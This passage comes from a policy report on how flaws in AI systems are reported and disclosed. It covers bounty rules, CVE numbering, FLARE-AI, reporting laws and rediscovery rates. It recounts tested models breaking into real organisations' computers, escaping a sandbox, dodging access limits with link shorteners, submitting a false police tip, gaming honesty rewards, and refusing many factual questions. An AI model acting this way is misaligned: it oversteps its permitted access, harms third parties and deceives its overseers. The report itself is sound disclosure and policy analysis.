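| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

Each percentage in the table is a share of the policies' mentions of that flaw, so the 90% for model extraction means nine mentions out of ten. Of all 264 vendors, at most ten (4%) had promised in writing to consider prompt injection, and at most three (1%) jailbreaks. The counts are so small that one company could change most of these percentages by several points.

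Vendors mostly accept reports of flaws that break a familiar security rule, such as keeping one customer's data from another, or that threaten the vendor's own property. Google excludes jailbreaks because each one affects only the session of the user who attempts it, and because preventing them completely may be impossible. OpenAI has argued that model flaws don't suit bounty programmes because it can't fix them directly. Google's first reason is reasonable when someone makes a chatbot swear, but it fails if the jailbroken model helps that user harm other people. Vendors have good reason not to promise a complete fix when one is so difficult, but a vendor that refuses the report loses a chance to prepare a mitigation.

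The policies also don't match the problems people report publicly. In a database of AI incidents, 41% of those involving these vendors concerned discrimination, toxic content or misinformation, yet only 5% of the vendors accept reports about such problems. The database relies heavily on news stories, so it probably overrepresents problems that make good headlines.

### Channels at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

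The largest developers accept reports but divide them among several channels. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared reporting forms as they stood between July 2025 and January 2026. Google's AI bounty programme recognised four kinds of prompt attack but accepted only three, and Google handled content complaints elsewhere. OpenAI took security reports through the bounty platform Bugcrowd and content complaints through its own form, but some problems could fit more than one channel. Anthropic had a disclosure form on HackerOne, another bounty platform, and was the only one of the three to allow anonymous reports. It also ran an invitation-only bounty programme for jailbreaks.

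These details may have changed since January, because vendors revise their rules often. Piao and colleagues found 205 AI-related policy changes between 2018 and 2025, most of them from 2023 onwards.

A finder who reports a model flaw through a feedback form may not get the deadlines, credit and legal promises of a security programme, even when following the vendor's instructions. For *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a study of failures in systems built on language models, the researchers used channels for model or safety feedback because the vendors' guidance separates a model's behaviour from security flaws. They sent the vendors their prompts and the models' responses, and claimed no reward.

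Finders may also not know which company to tell, because many applications run on another company's model and some don't disclose which one. Piao and colleagues want application makers either to forward relevant reports to the model's developer or to name the AI services they use and direct finders to the right policy.

### Whether a model can have a CVE number

If model flaws had CVE numbers, they would appear in the lists that security teams already use. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that models should almost never get them. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and software, compares a model to the database in an SQL injection attack. The database answers every query as designed, and the fault lies in the application that passes on a visitor's text unchecked. NVIDIA argues that a model that reveals training data or obeys a malicious prompt is also working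 normally, and that the application around it should have controlled who could query the model and what they could see.

NVIDIA would assign a number to a model flaw only if the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security property, and the flaw is specific enough to that model for a number to help users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks model flaws almost never meet either condition. The one exception it considers is a model that someone deliberately poisoned during training, because that flaw is specific to a particular file of weights.

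By contrast, CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability can cover flaws in AI models. It includes any set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". If a command makes a product reveal a customer's data, the product has a vulnerability whether the command exploited a database or a language model. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2021), by four researchers at CERT/CC's parent, the Software Engineering Institute, uses this definition in a thought experiment about giving CVE numbers to machine-learning flaws.

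This is a good answer to NVIDIA's argument that the model is working normally. A controller that obeys a stop command from anyone is also working as designed, and Forescout had good reasons to want such flaws numbered. NVIDIA's question about usefulness is harder to answer. A model's owner would learn nothing from a CVE number for its general weakness to prompt injection, since every language model would need one. The early record also fits NVIDIA's view fairly well. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) lists two CVE numbers for machine-learning systems, both given to products built around a model. One concerned an email filter that attackers could copy by studying its scores, and the other a way to run code through a language-model application.

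But the same test of usefulness justifies more exceptions than NVIDIA allows. Suppose an open-weight model has memorised patients' medical records and its developer releases a corrected version. Everyone who downloaded the old file should replace it, whether the records got into the model through an attack or through carelessness, and a CVE number is a standard way to tell them. A number is less useful for a hosted model, because customers have nothing to install. The best rule may be to number a model flaw when people can identify the affected version and do something about it.

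The organisations that run the CVE catalogue haven't settled which AI flaws qualify for it. According to Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem*, a working group formed in August 2024 has been drafting guidance on this. Meanwhile, AI tools are finding so many flaws in ordinary software that the programme has trouble keeping up. The CVE Program (2026) held a forum on the problem in July 2026, where some participants described a tenfold increase in reports and backlogs in publishing CVE records. The programme has also temporarily let OpenAI and Anthropic assign CVE numbers, but Cybersecurity Dive reports that this covers flaws their models discover in certain software.

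Finders don't always need a CVE number to warn the public. Cattell and colleagues mention a flaw in a Cylance malware detector that never received a CVE number, but CERT/CC still published a vulnerability note about it.

### Letting an independent panel decide

Cattell and colleagues propose a separate process for AI, called coordinated flaw disclosure. They define a flaw as any unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope, which includes bias as well as security problems. The vendor would state the intent and scope in a document called an extended model card, along with how often the model should err and which known problems the vendor won't fix soon.

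For example, a vendor might promise on a malware detector's card that it will raise no more than one false alarm per thousand harmless files. A single false alarm would then be expected, but a far higher rate for one customer would be a flaw because it exceeds the promised limit. This approach suits products that are expected to make some mistakes, and CVE rules have no equivalent.

A finder would submit the inputs and the bad outputs, and explain how the outputs contradict the card. The vendor would first check that the examples support the claim, then decide whether the behaviour falls within the card's scope. If the vendor rejected the report, the finder could appeal to an independent panel, which could look at the vendor's confidential data without passing it to the finder. Cattell and colleagues also want software to verify reports and repeat the tests later, since a flaw can return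 in a new version of the model.

The case for a panel is stronger for hosted models than for most other products, because the vendor may be the only one able to verify a report and can change the model before anyone else tries. The finder then has only old transcripts as evidence. When Forescout and a vendor disagreed about a controller, another researcher could buy one and check.

A vendor could still avoid many reports by writing a narrow card. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a card that describes a model as having no protections and excludes prompt injection. They would partly fix this by extending the card automatically once enough people use the model for some purpose, but they don't specify the threshold. They also don't explain what would make an unwilling vendor obey the panel.

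The process has had one substantial trial, at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2024. Participants received model cards and prepared reports with statistical evidence, and a panel settled disputes. Longpre and colleagues say this showed that structured outside testing is feasible at scale. It did, but reporting flaws at an organised event is much easier than disputing them with a vendor that never agreed to take part.

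### Legal protection and a shared coordinator

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by 34 authors, proposes a standard report form, legal protection for people who find flaws, and a centre to coordinate disclosures. Longpre and Appel, two of its authors, summarise it in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*.

The finder uses the form to report the system, the time, a description of the flaw, steps to reproduce it and the policy it violates. If the flaw is in a model's answers, the finder should also report how often the bad answers appear. That would help a vendor tell whether it has reproduced a fault that occurs in only one attempt in a hundred.

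Gathering such evidence may require sending hundreds of prompts automatically, but a vendor's terms of service may forbid automated data collection or reverse engineering. Longpre and Appel want vendors to promise not to take legal action unless they have evidence that a researcher broke their testing rules. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) adds that the protection should cover account bans. This is particularly important for hosted models because a finder can't test them without an account, whereas someone who owns a robot can keep testing it after a dispute with the vendor.

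Piao and colleagues found some form of safe harbour in 67% of the 48 policies that mentioned AI and 18% of the other 120, which means only about a fifth of the 264 vendors offer one. A safe harbour binds only the company that offers it, so a finder who tests one prompt on five companies' models needs a safe harbour from each.

The third proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center for flaws that affect several models or pass from a model to the products built on it. The centre would send each report to the affected developers, application makers, model-hosting sites and government agencies, and later to the public. It would set the disclosure window for sensitive flaws and help settle requests for more time. It would have saved Boucher's team much of its work on Trojan Source.

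CERT/CC could take on much of this work. Its parent institute decided in the summer of 2023 that it needed a dedicated AI Security Incident Response Team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, team lead Lauren McIlvenny describes a recurring problem in which someone who finds a flaw in one system doesn't check other vendors' systems for it and often tells only one company.

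### FLARE-AI and the survey behind it

FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI) is an attempt to build some of this infrastructure. Its designers first surveyed 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security coordinators and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations.

OpenAI's Bugcrowd form had seven fields, while a form from MITRE had 53. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports, and eight had some process for sharing reports or coordinating with other organisations. Only the forms from CERT/CC and Google asked whether the finder had already published the flaw or soon would, although recipients said they needed this information to decide which reports were urgent. The survey also found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw. Many of the AI researchers consulted didn't know that the reporting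 channels existed.

FLARE-AI accepts any kind of flaw and begins with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intent use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

If the answer to the last question is yes, FLARE-AI stops the report and directs the finder to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Otherwise, the first two answers determine whether the finder fills in a form for an incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard. Six fields are required, and a finder can fill in up to 30.

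The finder then gets a file that other organisations' software can read and a list of suggested recipients. FLARE-AI doesn't store the report by default, and the finder can download the file and send it without using the routing system. This limits the damage if someone breaks into FLARE-AI, since a central store of unrepaired flaws would be an obvious target.

### How a transferable flaw would pass through FLARE-AI

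Dropbox reported a variant of the ChatGPT attack only to OpenAI, although the variant reportedly worked on other developers' models too. FLARE-AI would have suited this case well. Dropbox's engineers would have answered that the flaw had caused no known harm but that an attacker could use it, which would make it a vulnerability. They would then have named each model they had tested, described the leaked text and given their planned publication date.

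FLARE-AI would have suggested sending the report to the developers of those models, to coordinators such as CERT/CC and to flaw databases. Dropbox could have removed any of these recipients. A report sent to CERT/CC goes into VINCE, which also handled Claroty's report on Universal Robots. Experts from CERT/CC and the AI response team review it and, if they think it's justified, contact other affected companies. They can also assign CVE numbers and publish a vulnerability note. Their review matters because automatic routing depends on the finder naming the right models, and Dropbox could not have tested every model that might share the flaw.

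Each developer would still have needed its own fix, and someone would have had to get them all to agree on one publication date. Sending the report to everyone at once would also have made a leak more likely, as the Trojan Source case showed. If anyone with a chatbot account can exploit a flaw, it might be safer to send the details to CERT/CC first and let its staff decide who else needs them.

A sample report in the FLARE-AI paper shows why the finder's answers matter. It describes the theft of the final layer of OpenAI's models and records that the flaw had already caused real-world harm, although the researchers had OpenAI's permission. It lists only OpenAI's systems, although Google also had to restrict its interface. The report is only an illustration, but a real one with the same answers would look more urgent than it was and might never reach Google.

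There is little evidence of FLARE-AI's use so far. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, released it as a demonstration on 1 July 2026. It could deliver reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. To reach others, finders had to send the report themselves, using the file and list of recipients it gave them. Before the release, security researchers tested prototypes by reporting real flaws they already knew about. They found unclear terms and questions that lacked an "unknown" option, which the designers corrected. These tests are useful evidence that people can complete the form, but the designers have given no figures for reports delivered or flaws repaired, and they leave a comparison with existing systems to future research.

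FLARE-AI could save finders considerable time, since Zhu and colleagues estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations can take a day or more. But vendors can still reject jailbreaks that their policies exclude, and the bounty rules that Boucher criticised can still reward finders for avoiding a shared coordinator.

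## Flaws that AI developers find themselves and the legal deadlines for reporting them

AI developers test their models more than anyone else does and keep records of what the models did, so they are often the only people who know that something went wrong. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published reports on misbehaviour they had found in their own models. Laws in Europe and California now set deadlines for reporting the worst cases to the authorities, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027.

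### When no outsider holds a deadline

When an employee finds a flaw, the company usually decides whether to publish it, when, and in how much detail, whereas an outside finder can publish on day 90 without the vendor's consent. The company also judges how serious the flaw is. Publication can bring bad press, lawsuits and questions from regulators, while staying silent does the company little harm unless an attacker, a rival or a departing employee reveals the flaw. St. Jude was in this position after its private security assessment of 2014, and it did little until Muddy Waters published.

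A developer that finds a flaw in its own model has reasonable arguments for keeping quiet. If nobody outside the company knows about it, the company can repair it before attackers get a hint. If the company hosts the model, customers don't need to be told about a fix because they have nothing to install. These arguments work well when the company has removed the flaw. They are weaker when it has only added a filter, because customers may want to limit what they let the model do. They are weaker still when other developers' models may share the flaw, or when the model has already affected someone outside the company.

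Industrial vendors have had longer than AI developers to deal with flaws they find themselves. The product security team at Siemens, one of the largest makers of industrial controllers, publishes advisories on a fixed day each month. It publishes one when customers have to act, for example by installing an update, whether an outsider or Siemens's own engineers found the flaw. Claroty reported that vendors' disclosures of their own flaws rose 69% in the first half of 2022 and exceeded those by independent researchers for the first time.

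These vendors have a practical reason to publish, since a factory that hasn't heard of a patch won't stop production to install it. When Universal Robots' testers found in 2026 that some network services kept running after the screen showed them as disabled, the company had to tell owners, because only owners could install the new version. A developer that hosts its model can fix a flaw without its customers' help, so it would publish almost nothing if it copied Siemens's rule literally. A better test for a hosted model would be whether the flaw affected anyone outside the company or could exist in other developers' models.

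OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September 2026, sets out which examples of misalignment the company will report, how it will disclose them and what each report will contain. Misalignment means that a model pursues something other than what its developer or user intended. OpenAI released the framework with six reports on behaviour it had observed over the previous six months. The framework is voluntary, so nobody can enforce it, but outsiders can use it as a written standard to hold the company to.

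### What Anthropic found in its own records

In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 transcripts from tests of Claude's hacking ability because OpenAI had disclosed that models under test had used an unknown vulnerability to escape a sealed environment. The transcripts record what a model read, wrote and did.

The search found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' computers. The models were supposed to attack a simulated network and had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left them connected. Anthropic disclosed the cases on 30 July. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the company contacted all three organisations, and the two it reached had not noticed the activity.

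The first search was also incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth case, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic missed it at first because it had overlooked a set of transcripts, which it noticed in August while collecting records to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. This wider search found the same four cases and no others of similar or worse severity. The result is reassuring, though Anthropic relied on one of its own models to judge the conduct of others.

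Most of the delay in these cases came before anyone at the company knew of anything to report. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that its earlier monitoring work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. The company had watched some high-risk tests in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Anthropic also describes a flaw that only an insider could have caught. In February 2026, while training the model Mythos Preview, staff noticed that it was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also collecting rewards meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a copy of the weights from before the flaw appeared, and changed the training tasks so that the model wouldn't learn it again. This is about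 as close as a developer can come to deleting a faulty line of code. It was possible because Anthropic found the flaw within days and still had the earlier weights, which is a strong reason for developers to look for flaws during training. Outsiders know about this repair only because Anthropic chose to describe it.

A company can also wrongly dismiss flaws found internally. When automated monitors flagged faulty training tasks, human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false alarms, and the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Software vendors make the same mistake with reports from outsiders, but the outsiders can still publish their findings.

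### The October 2026 report

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, covers less serious behaviour. It describes four kinds of action:

- Claude used a basic flaw in someone's software to run commands on a server.
- Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- Claude got around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
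- Claude used link-shortening services to get past limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

Anthropic calls most of these cases "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around an obstacle instead of stopping when it could not complete a task as given. No attacker was involved, but the tendency is still a flaw in the model's learned weights.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency. It described the real-world impact as minimal and withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

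The second reason is convincing for the server. When Claude broke into it, Anthropic was both the vendor of a misbehaving model and the accidental finder of a flaw in another organisation's software. The owner needed the details at once, and attackers shouldn't have been able to learn whose server it was before the owner repaired it. The reason is less convincing for a form that Claude should not have submitted, since that may not expose any weakness. Without names, readers also have to take Anthropic's word that the impact was minimal.

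Anthropic said it was modifying its training to make such behaviour less likely, and it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It had already changed how it runs risky tests after the July disclosures. A new monitor blocks a model's attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asked outside testers to confirm that a task can be solved before setting it, because a model facing an impossible task often looks for a workaround. It asked them to phrase limits as orders, such as "You should not access the internet". The models in the July cases had instead received a statement about their surroundings that turned out to be false.

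The suspension is the most dependable of these measures, because a model with no connection can't submit a form. But customers use Claude on the live internet, where Anthropic can't simply disconnect it, so they depend much more on the changes to training.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

One affected agency, the Philadelphia police, spoke publicly. On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent and carry out example tasks for randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police collect tips about open homicide cases. The model filled in the tip form and indicated that it might have information about a murder, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

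CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October and said it would publish its report two days later. Officers then searched the website's records and found the tip, which the system had marked as spam and never forwarded to the police.

The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", a complaint also reported in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026). The exact delay was 81 days. A 90-day disclosure window is the wrong standard here, even though the delay would fit within it, because attackers would have learned nothing from a private call to the police. If the spam filter had let the tip through, detectives could have spent weeks on it while a victim's family waited.

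It matters how much of the 81 days passed before Anthropic noticed the tip. Any delay up to then was a failure of monitoring, which is hard to fix quickly when a company has millions of transcripts. Further delay would be much harder to excuse, because a developer can tell the people affected as soon as it knows who they are, even if it needs weeks to work out why the model misbehaved.

### Governments and rivals as finders

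When an outsider finds a flaw, the vendor does not control the first announcement. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. AISI published its account on 4 August 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed 80 days later, on 23 October, alongside an independent report. The public had a warning while Anthropic was still investigating the causes.

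Competitors can also find flaws, as a team mostly from Google DeepMind did when it extracted training data from ChatGPT. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to test each other's publicly released models. Each company used its own tests and relaxed some of the outer safeguards on its own models so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved. Both published their findings on 27 August 2025.

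Each company found weaknesses in the other's models. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to cooperate with simulated requests for dangerous help. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, which reduced false answers but also made the models less useful. It also found that Claude resisted some jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's reasoning models did.

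A rival has the skill to find a flaw and a commercial reason to look hard. It also has a reason to make the other company look bad, so readers should want to see its methods. Mutual testing reduces that temptation because each company knows the other will publish too, but it could also encourage both to go easy on each other. Neither company appears to have done so in the 2025 exercise. The exercise's main weakness was that either company could decline to repeat it. It also covered only released models, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before the findings came out, so customers learned about some flaws in models that OpenAI was already replacing.

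### Four laws and their triggers

Voluntary reports leave the timing to the company. The four laws below take some of that choice away, but only after certain events.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | What others learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties since 11 September 2026 | An actively exploited vulnerability, or a severe incident affecting a product's security | Early warning within 24 hours, full notification within 72 hours, then a final report | A national computer security response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | The vendor must inform affected users |
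| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | A serious incident, such as a death or serious damage to property | Without undue delay | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No automatic publication |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour cases | Anonymised annual summaries from 2027 |
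| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Annual reports from that office |

The Cyber Resilience Act has the shortest deadlines. According to the European Commission's summary of the reporting duties, *Cyber Resilience Act*, a vendor files each report once, through a single platform. The team that receives it passes it to its counterparts in other countries where the vendor sells the product, but can delay this in exceptional cases for security reasons. The final report on a severe incident is due within a month. For an exploited vulnerability, it is due 14 days after a remedy becomes available. The regulation itself counts a mitigation as a remedy, so a developer can't postpone the final report indefinitely by arguing that a model flaw has no complete fix.

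A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission, so a researcher's good-faith test doesn't count. The drafters presumably had human attackers in mind. If a model under test breaks into a stranger's server on its own, as Claude did, it is unclear whether the maker of the server's software must report the vulnerability as actively exploited.

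The AI Act's reporting duty applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. The act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death, damage to property, serious harm to health or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Developers must report such incidents "without undue delay". A code of practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, sets deadlines of two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

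SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

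A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. New York amended the RAISE Act before it took effect, largely adopting California's definitions but setting a much shorter reporting deadline. The act's main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

### When the Cyber Resilience Act covers a model

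The Cyber Resilience Act applies to "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software sold in the EU. It also covers remote data processing that a product needs to perform one of its functions, if the vendor designed that processing or was responsible for its design. Whether the law covers a model therefore depends on how the developer delivers it to users.

The clearest case is a robot that runs a model on its own computer, because the model is part of a product and the robot's maker has to report. The same should hold if the robot depends on a model that its maker runs on a server. A chatbot that people reach only through a website is normally a service, and other EU rules cover the security of cloud services. If the developer also sells a phone app that can't work without the hosted model, the app is a product and the model probably counts as its remote data processing. The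 law could therefore cover the same weights for customers who use the app but not for those who use the website.

Reporting duties are less clear when a robot maker rents another company's hosted model. The robot maker didn't design the model and can't repair it, but it is still responsible for the robot and would have to report an exploited flaw that affects the robot. To meet a 24-hour deadline, it would need a contract requiring the model's developer to notify it promptly. An open-weight model released free of charge, outside any commercial activity, is generally exempt, but a company that builds the model into a robot and sells it takes on the reporting duty for the whole product.

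The regulation defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw in a product that a cyber threat can exploit. This definition is broader than the wording "software, hardware, or configuration" in the 2026 guidance from CISA and its partners, and it should cover a robot that obeys malicious instructions hidden in text. The reporting duty also applies to products already on the market, so it extends to attacks on a vendor's older robots.

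### A serious flaw that nobody has exploited

Suppose a company sells a warehouse robot in Europe, California and New York and runs the frontier model that steers it. During a routine test, the company's staff find that an attacker could make the model ignore the robot's safety limits. The flaw has hurt nobody, and the staff find no sign in the company's records that anyone has exploited it.

| Law | Must the company report the flaw? | What would change the answer |
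|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | No | Evidence of a malicious attack, or a severe security incident |
| AI Act | No | Serious harm that resulted from the model |
| SB 53 | No | A death or injury of the kinds listed, or deception by the model that met the law's test |
| RAISE Act | Probably not | Much the same events as in California |

Ordinary product-safety rules may still require the company to tell national authorities about a dangerous robot. But none of these four laws requires it to report the flaw in the model, however serious. California's rule on deception, which requires no injury, comes closest. If the model had hidden the problem from the company's monitors during normal use, and this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, the company would have 15 days to report it.

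The false tip in Philadelphia probably would not have triggered any of the four laws either, since it injured nobody and disrupted nothing important. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July are less clear-cut, because a signatory of the EU code might have to treat unauthorised access to real companies' systems as a serious cybersecurity breach and report it within five days.

There are good reasons to exempt unexploited flaws from mandatory reporting. While the EU was drafting the Cyber Resilience Act, more than 50 security experts warned in an open letter that sending details of unrepaired flaws to government agencies would create a store of secrets for spies and criminals to steal. If companies had to report every flaw their tests found, that store would be much larger, and officials would struggle to find the urgent cases in it.

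The reporting period generally starts only when the company becomes aware of an event, which is the weakness of this approach. Someone who finds a burgled factory or a hijacked robot may tell its maker, but an attack on a hosted model may leave traces only in the developer's records. A company that checks few of its records will therefore report fewer incidents than one that checks them all. Anthropic needed two searches to find the incident of January 2026, and none of the four reporting duties, by itself, would have required either search.

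Some other duties cover flaws that nobody has exploited. The Cyber Resilience Act lets anyone report a vulnerability voluntarily, and from 11 December 2027 it will require vendors to publish information about vulnerabilities they have fixed, once an update is available. The publication rule is close to Siemens's present practice and makes no exception for flaws found by the vendor's own staff. It is less clear how the rule would apply if the vendor had only put a better filter around a model. In California, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally, normally every three months. A summary might mention the robot's flaw if it were severe enough, but the public would not see the summary.

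### What embedded evaluators may publish

Since October 2026, some outsiders have been able to look for flaws from inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR staff members would have access similar to that of employees. METR writes its own reports, and Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions but can't stop publication. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

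OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study AI models. Each works within a scope it has agreed with OpenAI and publishes its own conclusions. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

Under these arrangements, the finder is an outside evaluator with access to the company's internal records. It can discover incidents that no victim has noticed and describe flaws in models the public has never used. Of the two evaluators' positions, METR's at Anthropic looks stronger on paper because the company has expressly given up its veto. A request for delay is weaker than a veto, but an evaluator that hopes to keep its access may find such a request hard to refuse.

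The power to redact also needs watching. A company can legitimately remove a victim's name, a customer's data and, at least until a repair is ready, the exact method of an attack. It has less reason to remove the date it learned of an incident, because that date doesn't help attackers. In the Philadelphia case, the date would show whether Anthropic was slow to notice the false tip or slow to report it.

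## How long to wait, how much to publish and when to apply public pressure

METR and the other embedded evaluators have agreed with AI developers on what they may publish and who can delay publication. A finder without such an agreement has to decide how long to wait for a repair, how much detail to release, and whether to put public pressure on a vendor that does nothing. These decisions depend mainly on how soon someone else is likely to find the flaw and how long a repair takes to reach the people at risk.

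### The chance that someone else finds the flaw

Suppose that other people find a flaw at a constant rate of *r* per day. The chance that at least one of them has found it by day *T* is

1 − e^(−*rT*)

We can calculate *r* from the share of flaws that others refind within a year. If that share is 20%, then 80% stay hidden for 365 days, so e^(−365*r*) = 0.8 and *r* is about 0.0006. The chance that someone else finds the flaw during a 90-day disclosure window is then 5.4%. It falls to 1.4% if others refind only 5.7% of flaws in a year, and rises to 49% if they refind 20% in a month.

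Ablon and Bogart (2017) calculated the 5.7% in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. They had access to more than 200 exploits for flaws that had no public patch when a private group found them, and checked how many of the flaws other people had since found and disclosed. Their median for 90-day periods was 0.87%, lower than the formula's 1.4%, but the results varied widely between periods. They counted a flaw as refound only if it became public, so their data would not include an attacker who found the same flaw and kept quiet.

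The 20% is near the top of the range that Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found in *Taking Stock*. They searched 2,679 vulnerability records from four software projects for serious flaws that two different parties had reported. The share was 10.8% for Google's Chrome browser, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. An earlier version, whose abstract appears in Schneier (2017), *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery*, gave 15% to 20% for the whole dataset. The researchers lowered this to 12.7% after discovering that Google's automatic testing tools had created many of the Chrome duplicates.

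These data also show that the rediscovery rate isn't constant. Given Android's annual figure, the formula predicts that others would rediscover 5.9% of flaws within 90 days, but they had rediscovered 20.2% within three months. For Chrome, it predicts 2.6%, but the actual figure was 9.5%. More than 60% of the rediscoveries happened in the first month. One likely reason is that some flaws are easier to find than others, so several people quickly find the easy ones, while the hard ones can stay hidden for years.

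Most of the rediscovery of flaws in the first three months happened in the first month, which slightly weakens the case for shorter windows. Publishing after one month instead of three would have avoided only about a third of that rediscovery for Android and about a quarter for Chrome. The true benefit is probably larger, because people have little reason to report a duplicate once a patch is out, so rediscoveries in the later months are undercounted.

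### Whether AI tools have raised the rate

Nobody has published a comparable rate for flaws found with AI, so 20% a month is only an illustration. There is some evidence that the rate has risen. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large open-source projects, asked other maintainers about it in April 2026. In a message quoted in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Walton, 2026), he wrote that he was "sorely tempted" to assume that others could easily find any flaw found with a language model.

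In a later message under the same title, Stanley (2026) summarised some reasons his colleagues gave him for keeping reports private. One was that AI services are slow and expensive, so saying that anyone could repeat the discovery is like saying that anyone can find any flaw with enough time and money. That is a fair reply for an obscure program but less convincing for a popular one, because many people are already paying to search popular programs with the same few models.

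Stanley also described leaks, which the rediscovery studies don't measure. His projects were handling so many private reports that some leaked early by accident, and developers were pasting confidential reports into public AI services to get help with repairs. A leak ends the secrecy just as rediscovery does, so a finder should add the rate of leaks to the rate of rediscovery.

Flaws in language models may be especially easy to rediscover. Several people came across the odd behaviour behind the ChatGPT training-data attack within about a month of the researchers who reported it, and two teams worked out at about the same time how to steal a model's final layer. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private. The companies did not say whether these were the same weaknesses, and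 they withheld the discovery dates, so outsiders cannot calculate a rediscovery rate from this case.

Someone who rediscovers a flaw may be harmless. If others refind 20% of flaws a month and one in ten of them is an attacker, the chance that anyone refinds a particular flaw within 90 days is about 49%, but the chance that an attacker does is about 6.5%. The one in ten is a guess, and a finder has no good way to check it. Still, the example shows why a high rate of rediscovery doesn't automatically justify publishing at once, which would inform every attacker who reads the report.

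### A controller, a hosted model and an open-weight model

The table applies the three rates to plausible repair times. The five days come from OpenAI's second filter against the training-data attack, the 180 days from the average delay of advisories in OT:ICEFALL, and the two years from the lower end of Lee's estimate for plant owners. The other two times are assumptions.

| Repair | Assumed time | Chance of rediscovery at 5.7% a year | At 20% a year | At 20% a month |
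|---|---|---|---|---|
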